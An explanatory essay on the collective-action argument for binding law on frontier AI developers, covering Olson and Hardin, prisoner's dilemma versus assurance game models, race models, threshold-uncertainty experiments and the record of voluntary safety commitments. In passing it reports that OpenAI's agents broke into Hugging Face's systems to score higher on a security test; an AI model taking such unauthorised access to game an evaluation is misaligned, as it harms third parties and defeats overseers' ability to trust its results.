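# The collective-action case for binding law on all frontier AI developers

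## What is the argument, and who makes it?

The collective-action case for binding law holds that no company building the most capable AI can slow down alone, because it would lose ground to its competitors, and that only rules a government enforces on all of them can change this. Economists and ecologists used the same reasoning long before it was applied to AI, to explain why trade unions want compulsory membership and why herders ruin a shared pasture. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement saying that competition kept each company from slowing down by itself.

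A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clear examples. In a collective-action problem, everyone in a group would gain if all held back, yet each has a reason not to hold back alone. Suppose the developers agree to keep new models off the market until safety tests are finished. A developer defects if it keeps racing while the others honor the agreement. Defecting is tempting because the defector benefits from the others' caution and also takes their customers.

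Binding law means rules that a state imposes and enforces on every developer they cover, including those that object. The state can require a licence to train or release models above a certain power, block releases, halt training runs, fine companies that break the rules, and send inspectors to find violations. A company's pledge, even a sincere one, has no such enforcement behind it.

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

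1. Each frontier developer has reason to race, meaning to advance its models' capabilities as fast as it can.
2. All of them would nonetheless prefer that everyone held back than that everyone raced.
3. Voluntary promises of restraint break under competition.
4. Antitrust law, which polices agreements between competitors, stops the developers from binding one another privately.
5. A state can impose a common rule on developers and enforce it.
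6. That rule can reach enough of the developers that matter.

Therefore, holding back the race requires binding law.

Later sections test these premises. The argument can fail in two opposite ways, because the problem is easier to solve than it looks or because it is harder. If companies keep their promises, or can lawfully sign enforceable contracts with one another, a law might still be convenient but would not be strictly necessary. If the state cannot detect violations, or if the race continues in another country, the law would impose burdens and achieve little.

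### Where the idea comes from

The economist Mancur Olson gave the general argument its modern form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree about the goal. Social scientists had mostly assumed that they would.

For example, suppose one unit of effort produces ten units of benefit, spread evenly over a group of a thousand. Anyone who puts in a unit gets back only a hundredth of one. So nobody contributes, although if everyone did, each member would put in one unit and get back ten. Olson saw two solutions, coercion and a separate reward that goes only to members who do their share. He applied this to unions, among other cases, and concluded that in most circumstances they cannot survive without some form of compulsory membership.

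In a group of five, the same person pays one and gets back two, and may well act without waiting for anybody. Olson therefore said that his conclusion did not fully apply to small groups. He expected some voluntary effort there, but too little, since each member weighs the whole cost of the next unit against only a fraction of its benefit. He also noticed that the largest members tend to contribute more than their share while the small ones free-ride.

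This exception matters for AI because there are few frontier developers. Olson's theory implies that they will show some restraint voluntarily, and that the biggest will supply most of it. Even this may not hold for AI, because money that one shipowner puts into a lighthouse stays useful if nobody else pays, whereas a developer that holds a model back for three months may achieve nothing if a rival releases an equally capable one in the meantime. Olson's book therefore cannot settle the third premise by itself, and much depends on whether racing benefits a developer whatever the others do, or only when the others race.

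The argument is older than Olson. Taylor, in *Introduction to The Possibility of Cooperation*, credits Hobbes and Hume with the first full statements of it, and finds some of its ideas in Chinese texts of the fourth and third centuries BC. But Olson's version caught on, and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

The ecologist Garrett Hardin supplied the remedy's best-known phrase, "Mutual Coercion Mutually Agreed Upon", which heads the section on solutions in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin 1968). The paper describes herders on an open pasture, each of whom gains by adding one more animal, until the grass is gone. To show why coercion is needed, Hardin used the example of a bank robber, who treats the bank as if it were a commons. Nobody imagines that appealing to the robber's sense of responsibility would be enough to prevent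 the robbery. Hardin also thought that fixed prohibitions suit a complicated and crowded world badly because they make no allowance for circumstances, and that societies add administrative law to their statutes for this reason.

The second half of the phrase, "mutually agreed upon", is what applies to AI companies. A herder can vote for a limit on herds without inconsistency while adding animals until the limit takes effect, because the herder objects only to holding back alone. By the same reasoning, a developer can race today and lobby for a law against racing. The theory predicts that a sincere company would do both, so doing both doesn't prove hypocrisy, although critics often treat it as proof and some companies may be hypocritical.

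### From pastures to AI companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, applied the reasoning to AI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Companies have several reasons to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators step in. Askell and colleagues suspected that these reasons are weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Testing also delays release, which is a serious disadvantage if being first to market brings a lasting advantage. Companies may then take less care than they would like. If many of them do want to take more, as Askell and colleagues believed, they face a collective-action problem.

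The argument depends heavily on the advantage of being first, as Askell and colleagues acknowledged. Latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneer's research and learn from its mistakes. Askell and colleagues therefore presented their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which going first is at least moderately valuable. They also allowed that the race may be a permanent contest to stay ahead, in which the pressure to cut corners is greatest when the leaders are close together. The American laboratories are close together now, rarely more than a few months apart by Amodei's account, which Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

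Askell and colleagues did not conclude that only a law would do. They listed five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

- developers trust one another;
- they gain a lot if all cooperate;
- they lose little if they cooperate and others do not;
- they gain little by exploiting others' cooperation;
- they all lose heavily if nobody cooperates.

The paper suggests ways to improve those conditions, such as joint safety research and opening more of the development process to oversight. It leaves the role of law as an open question. It supports the first two premises, under the stated assumptions, and treats the third as something companies might still prove wrong.

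It also contains a different argument for regulation, which is easy to confuse with this one. Some harms fall on people who never bought the product. Faulty brakes, for example, endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. A company has too little reason to prevent such harms, and that would justify rules even if every developer were happy to race. The collective-action argument needs the second premise, which the argument from harm to bystanders does not, but it also implies that the companies facing the law have their own reason to support it.

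### Who argues it in 2026

The fullest version comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who reached it in stages. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he wrote that laws requiring companies only to disclose their safety practices were no longer enough. He proposed a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. His case rested mainly on public safety, and competition played a small part. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, published the same month, came closer to the collective-action argument by saying that no single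 company should decide the pace of AI.

In July the argument spread to the companies' staff. OpenAI's agents had just broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to score higher on a security test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace its work to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the same week employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of them have signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories wrote that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means holding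 back development so that safety work keeps up.

That request stops well short of a law. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement, and stressed that it asks only for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) found its wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested that this may reflect the politics of the time, since the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few published rules. The term "governance tools" could mean a licensing agency, a treaty, or a private agreement with good monitoring. The signatories also differ in their views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment that nobody will stop unilaterally and that survival depends on coordination, while John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories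 to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. As a group, they have committed to the first premise and more or less to the second.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) goes further and sets out three steps, which developers and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with lasting, employee-like access, who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this alone and called on governments to require the same of its competitors.
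2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is "legally challenging", Amodei wrote, and needs government support, chiefly because of antitrust law.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, so far as anyone can verify that they comply.

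No promise, contract or statute can restrain a race if nobody can tell who is breaking it. The first step addresses this problem, which underlies several of the premises.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Its elements are risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Parekh, the testing rules would come with power to block internal training as well as releases, which the June proposal did not include. Amodei still rejects a complete stop, calling it infeasible and undesirable. He would also let US states pass stricter laws than the federal one and would keep companies liable in court. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these passages with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

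Others accept the need for legal compulsion but think Amodei's version is inadequate. In *Alex Amadori's Shortform*, Alex Amadori of the campaign group ControlAI responded to the June essay by arguing that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, because controls on release come too late. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to Amodei as the advocate. He pointed out that bank supervisors work inside banks only because the state requires it, and predicted that evaluators who sit at Anthropic's desks on a fraction of Anthropic's salaries will end up applying for jobs there. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both the companies and national governments.

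### A strong claim and a weak one

The argument has two versions. The strong one concludes that only binding law can hold the race back, and the weak one that binding law would do so better, or more reliably, than the alternatives. The six premises yield the strong claim only if they hold almost without exception. A single voluntary arrangement that lasted through hard competition would refute the strong claim but not the weak one. Anyone who makes the weak claim, however, must compare the law's costs, delays and mistakes with those of the best voluntary scheme.

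Although Amodei talks about legislation, he makes the weak claim. He believes in what he calls a race to the top, in which one company's good practices spread because they attract talent and customers. He writes that job candidates who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. The advantage in attracting talent and customers is Olson's separate reward, a private benefit that goes to those who do their share, and it would make voluntary restraint more durable than the third premise allows. Karpf is nearer to the strong claim, at least about monitoring, which he thinks industry captures whenever the state does not back it. His example is the auditor Arthur Andersen and its client Enron.

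A writer in Lawfare takes a middle position, arguing that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages cooperation on safety and that policymakers should protect such cooperation more clearly. On this view, the law might only need to permit an agreement rather than require restraint. The same writer notes that a leading developer has said it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is good evidence for the second premise, at least for one company.

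The opponents have little in common. President Trump called the premise of Amodei's September essay a "sick conspiracy" and said that pacing would hand China an advantage (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). The Chinese side, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War tactic". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that the developers train on, also disagreed (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Others suspect self-interest. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", and *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition.

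## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game?

In its July 2026 report on the employees' statement, Axios called the race a classic prisoner's dilemma because any company that slowed alone would risk defeat. This fairly describes the developers' position, but it would also be true in an assurance game. The two games differ in what a developer would do if it knew its rivals were holding back, and a government that wants to end the race needs a different law for each.

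In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each player's best choice whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In an assurance game, each player prefers restraint if the other is restrained too, and races only if it doubts that the other will show restraint.

### The two games in numbers

Suppose that developers A and B each choose once between pacing and racing, and neither sees the other's choice in time to react. The numbers below stand for how much each developer likes an outcome, all things considered, with A's number first. Here is a prisoner's dilemma:

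| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 for pacing and 5 for racing. If B races, A gets 1 for pacing and 2 for racing. Racing is one point better either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 2 when both could have had 4.

It takes only one change to make this an assurance game. Racing against a pacer now brings 3 instead of 5:

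| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A developer might value racing while its rival paces at only 3, because a lead won by skipping safety work could end in a disaster that ruins the winner too. A's best choice then depends on what it expects B to do. Let p be the probability A assigns to B pacing. Pacing gives A 4 with probability p and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 3p. Racing gives 3 with probability p and 2 otherwise, which averages 2 + p. Pacing is at least as good when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, which means A must think B at least 50% likely to pace. If both pace, neither gains by switching alone. The same is true if both race, since a developer that stops racing alone drops from 2 to 1.

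The 50% threshold depends on the numbers chosen, and it is harder to reach with more rivals. If A faces four rivals who decide independently, and a single racer is enough to spoil the arrangement, A must think each rival about 84% likely to pace for the chance that all four pace to reach 50%.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the law has to change the payoffs. A penalty that reliably takes more than one point from a racer makes pacing the better choice whatever the rival does, though the size of the fine needed depends on the chance of getting caught. If the game is played once, inspection without a penalty achieves nothing, because A still prefers racing (5) to pacing (4) even when certain that B is pacing.

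In an assurance game, each developer already wants to pace if the others do, so the law has to make them confident that the others will. Inspectors give A better grounds for believing that B is pacing, and they limit the damage if B isn't. If they report B's racing so quickly that A loses only a tenth of a point before it can respond, A needs to think B just 9% likely to pace for pacing to be its better choice. A credible guarantee, such as a state's power to halt any developer that races, adds further confidence, and the state will seldom have to use that power if developers believe it would. Even a fine of half a point, too small to matter in the prisoner's dilemma, cuts the required probability from 50% to 25%.

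The strong version of the collective-action case, that only binding law can restrain the race, is much easier to defend if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because somebody then has to punish defectors and the state is the obvious candidate. In an assurance game, a private inspector whom everyone trusts might be enough.

### More rivals, and more knowledge of them

Real developers also decide how much care to take while competing with several rivals, whose strength they may or may not know. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models that decision.

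"Racing to the Precipice" models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

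If a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, cutting its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. The cut also slightly raises the chance of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain equals the expected loss when s = μ/(en). If that value is 1 or more, the team chooses complete safety.

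This is why extra teams raise the danger. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its carelessness is less likely to matter, but being careless improves its chances as much as before. In the formula, a large μ also makes the race safer, because when skill varies widely, skimping on precautions rarely changes who wins.

Knowing rivals' capabilities is harmful for a different reason. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but a close runner-up could overtake it by cutting corners, so the leader has to cut corners first. The leader's safety level settles at its lead divided by e, so a leader with a narrow lead is reckless. Teams that don't know their rivals' capabilities can't tell when they are nearly tied, so they take an average amount of care.

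Putting μ = 2 and e = 1 into the formulas in the paper gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

If enmity falls by half, the 60% drops to 20%, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and merging them. They also found exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. When skill matters little and enmity is low, the race can be safer if teams know each other's capabilities than if they know only their own.

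These results rest on strong assumptions: one team wins everything, each team chooses its safety level once, and no team can respond to another's recklessness or strike a deal with it. The prize may not go to a single winner. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) reported that several teams often reached transformative AI together, based on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which players run governments and AI companies. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more care than the equilibrium gives. Even without an agreement, the two teams that know nothing take complete precautions, so a race for an enormous prize does not always make the racers reckless.

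The finding about knowledge complicates Amodei's plan, which starts with embedded evaluators in every company. If developers race harder when they know how close their rivals are, evaluators could make the race worse. But unlike real developers, the teams in this model never get to respond to what they learn.

### A race in which firms can respond

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. Each firm can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing flat out), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1.

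Danger depends on the frontier, the capability of whichever firm is ahead. No disaster can happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard, or rate at which disasters arrive, rises or stays the same as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't restore safety at once, because existing models stay dangerous until safety catches up.

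Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when both advance.

Now start both firms exactly on the threshold. If they pace, which here means moving along with the threshold at speed g, their profits grow at rate g(α − β). With a discount rate r, that stream of profit is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) for each unit of starting profit. If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate α − β, but a constant hazard λ works like an extra discount rate, and the stream is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much when

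r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

The discount rate cancels, which leaves

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. If g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.4, profits grow at 0.2 when both firms pace and at 0.4 when both race, so racing adds 0.2 and the hazard must be at least 0.2 to cancel it. If time is measured in years, a hazard of 0.2 means roughly an 18% chance of disaster in each year of racing. When the hazard rises as the firms move away from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing the same value as the rising one.

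The condition compares two futures that the firms choose together. If a firm slows while its rival races regardless, it loses α for each unit of capability it gives up, without regaining the β it would get if the rival slowed too. Slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, which keeps α − β at 0.4, this second cutoff is 0.5, or about a 39% chance of disaster a year.

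| Effective hazard | What can last | What both firms would choose together |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Racing only | Racing |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Racing or pacing | Pacing |
| Above 0.5 | Pacing only | Pacing |

Between the two cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game. Both would rather pace together, but if each expects the other to race, both race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead would earn 0.3396 per unit of starting profit if it slowed to the safe speed until its rival, which never stops racing, caught up. It would earn 0.3448 by racing from the beginning, and that 1.5% difference is enough to make it race. The gap between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so the more a rival's progress hurts a firm, the wider the range in which the outcome depends on whether the firms trust each other to pace.

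Below 0.2 there is no collective-action problem between the firms, because both prefer to race. The second premise of the argument, that all developers would rather everyone held back, is then false. The harm to everyone else, which these firms ignore, might still justify a law. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits, and note that firms that cared about wider losses would pace more readily.

The model has no government, so the firms themselves must enforce pacing. Each firm can pace as long as both have paced, and race forever after either breaks the pattern. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat keeps both firms pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much to them as racing. A rival's fear of disaster also protects a firm, because the rival would lose everything too. From this, Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any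 given date. The bound holds in every equilibrium if safety advances at more than half of full speed and the firms discount the future heavily enough.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.08 and 0.2 at g = 0.8. But when the hazard starts from zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk, however close safety research comes to full speed. If safety has fallen far behind, the leader in this model never slows down, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

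Secrecy can turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that see a rival's new capability only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can race unseen during the lag, and by the time its rival retaliates it has a permanent lead. If we combine the figures above with a constant hazard of 0.3 and a discount rate of 0.5 a year, their formula implies that pacing survives a lag of up to about fourteen months. With a hazard of 0.25, closer to the lower cutoff, the limit is about seven months. These numbers only illustrate the formula, because nobody has measured α or β for AI companies. Beyond the limit, both firms would still prefer joint pacing to joint racing, but each would gain by cheating. Pacing survives any lag only when the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff.

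Fudenberg and Koh name embedded evaluators as a way to shorten the lag. Their result is compatible with the one in *Racing to the Precipice*, though the two seem opposed. Developers may race harder if they know how strong their rivals are, but they can more safely keep a bargain if they know whether their rivals are keeping it. An evaluator could report that a company is keeping to the agreed pace without revealing how good its unreleased models are.

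### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms always know exactly where the safety threshold is. AI developers don't, and experiments on climate negotiations suggest that this difference matters greatly for cooperation. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argued that when crossing a known threshold would be disastrous enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". No country wants its own shortfall to push everyone past the threshold, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested this with human players and found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no difference to cooperation, while uncertainty about where the threshold lay made it collapse.

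In a more exact follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. Ten of the chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group, and every member lost €15 if the group's total fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it lay in a range, such as 140 to 160, with every value equally likely.

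A student who buys one more €1 chip gets 5 cents back, so the chip costs 95 cents. Once the group has reached the range, if that range is ten chips wide, the chip cuts the risk of losing €15 by 10 percentage points. That is worth €1.50 to the student, so even a selfish student should buy it. If the range is twenty chips wide, the chip is worth only 75 cents to the student, so a selfish student should keep the money, although the chip is worth €7.50 to the group. The students have a coordination problem if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips (15/0.95) and a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider.

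Before contributing, each student announced a pledge, which bound nobody. The results were:

| Threshold | Groups of ten that avoided catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 for certain; the other 6 with at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None; one group cut the risk by 7% | 18% |

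Doubling the range from ten chips to twenty was enough to make both cooperation and the students' honesty collapse. The students came from the same pool and made the same sort of non-binding promise, but whether they kept it depended largely on whether doing so was in their interest.

The loss is also larger for AI than it looks, because developers disagree about more than a twenty-chip range. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that there is no scientific consensus on how likely AI is to threaten humanity's existence, and experts who can't agree on that are unlikely to agree on the capability at which the danger begins. Each developer can then tell itself that its next model probably won't cross the line. Safety testing might narrow the range, but Barrett and Dannenberg warn that early signals of a tipping point arrive late and can be wrong.

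A legislature could instead set a limit itself, for example by requiring a licence to train models beyond a measured level of capability. Developers would know exactly where the limit was, but crossing it would not in itself cause a disaster, so the state would have to punish those who did. Barrett and Dannenberg make the same point about climate, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

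One can object that companies deal with each other for years, while these students played for real only once, with a few euros at stake. Repeated dealing does help, as Fudenberg and Koh's retaliating firms show. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* also reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperate more than groups facing none.

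### Would developers slow down if their rivals did?

Complaints about the disadvantage of slowing alone don't show which game the developers are in, because a developer that slows alone gets a payoff of 1 in both tables. Anthropic's view that a unilateral pause would achieve little, which the writer in Lawfare endorses, is also true in both. The race is an assurance game if a developer that was sure of its rivals' restraint would join them, and a prisoner's dilemma if it would exploit them.

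Several developers have said they would join a slowdown, including one that expects it would slow or pause if others verifiably did. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company in the world were willing. He answered, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). OpenAI goes further in its charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead (*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). After Amodei's September essay, other leaders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, joined the call for a slowdown (Gibson, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, 2026).

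At face value, these statements express the preferences of an assurance game, but they don't bind the developers that make them. A developer that plans to race still gains if its rivals pace, both in the assurance game (3 rather than 2) and in the prisoner's dilemma (5 rather than 2), so it has reason to encourage them to pace whatever it intends to do itself. The offers also come with conditions that have never been met, and OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival was safety-conscious enough to help. In the Intelligence Rising sessions, players running companies typically stressed safety to governments and neglected it internally, and deception was common even after they had agreed to slow down. This evidence is weak because it consists of three facilitators' recollections of role-play, but it is what one would expect if developers' statements are a poor guide to their intentions.

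A company's position in the race also affects which agreements it would accept. Karpf points out that when Amodei proposed slowing all developers, Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader likes an agreement that freezes the ranking. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, by contrast, the leader slows while the follower races until it has caught up, so the leader gives up its advantage. Followers would have far more reason to accept those terms than the ones Amodei proposed.

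Developers who are behind may be harder to persuade to develop safely than those who are ahead. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development while watching an opponent. They responded to the opponent's earlier choices, as players in an assurance game would, but those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

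Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a developer's willingness to cooperate than offers are. Altman said that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke into Hugging Face and did not wait for other developers to do the same. But the breach itself gave OpenAI reasons to pause, so the pause is weak evidence of how it would treat a rival that was holding back. Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators is more informative, though it does not commit the company to slowing down. A developer planning to cheat on a pacing agreement would want to hide its progress for as long as possible, and evaluators who can report what they see make that harder.

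The assurance game better describes what the heads of the largest developers say they want, but the prisoner's dilemma better describes their working conditions, because they keep their strongest models to themselves and nobody knows where the danger starts. Inspection and a clear legal limit could change those conditions without changing anyone's preferences.

Penalties would still be necessary, because the developers are not all alike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may decide the outcome, and cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed at human-level AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects are nowhere near the frontier, but one incautious developer at the frontier is enough to cause a race. Suppose that four of five leading developers would slow down if all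 the others did, and that the fifth will race regardless. The four know that one developer will race, so they race too. Outsiders can't tell which developer is the fifth, because it will have made the same offer to slow down as the rest.

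## Have voluntary promises held under competition?

The third premise of the argument is that voluntary safety promises break under competition. AI companies have made many such promises since 2023, and the best test is what a company did once a promise began to slow it down. Most of the promises were never tested this way. A company can publish a model's known faults and pay outsiders who find security holes without falling behind, because these are small burdens compared with holding the model back while a rival releases its own.

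### The pause letter of 2023

On March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed.

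No major developer announced a pause in response to the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own developer, xAI, in July. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

The episode is weak evidence for the third premise because nobody had promised anything. A laboratory could also have refused to pause even without pressure from rivals if it thought a slightly better GPT-4 would be harmless. Musk's conduct fits the theory if he wanted a common halt and did not get one, but it fits equally well if he was a latecomer who wanted six months to catch up.

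### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House, none of which limited how fast they could develop AI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following July. They promised to have people attack their models to find flaws, share information about risks, and protect their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy and run. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated content, report what their models could and could not do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

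Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments, such as whether the company runs a program to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence that the company had done what it said.

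The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst at securing their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero.

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to disclose how they protect their model weights. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security hardly develop models. The White House set up no way to verify compliance, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the shortfall comes from companies not disclosing what they did and how much from companies not acting. They also cannot tell whether the high scorers changed their behavior or were already doing what they promised.

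The companies competing hardest complied best, the opposite of what we would expect if competition were the main reason for poor compliance. The six highest scorers, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' joint safety body. They probably have more safety staff and publish more, which raises scores under this method. The commitments also included very little that would have slowed the companies down, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether they would keep promises that did.

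At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made commitments that could have slowed them down. They agreed to publish safety policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to name thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the extreme case, a company that could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds would not develop or deploy the model at all.

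Most of the leading American developers published a policy by the deadline, although xAI's was only a draft, and several smaller signatories missed it. The weakness was that each company chose its own thresholds, decided for itself whether a model had crossed them, and could rewrite its policy at any time.

### How two safety policies changed

Anthropic had written the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into levels of danger, based on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind the level its models had reached, and to resume only when the safeguards caught up. OpenAI published its own version, the Preparedness Framework, three months later.

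In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic had added a similar provision in a footnote to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024.

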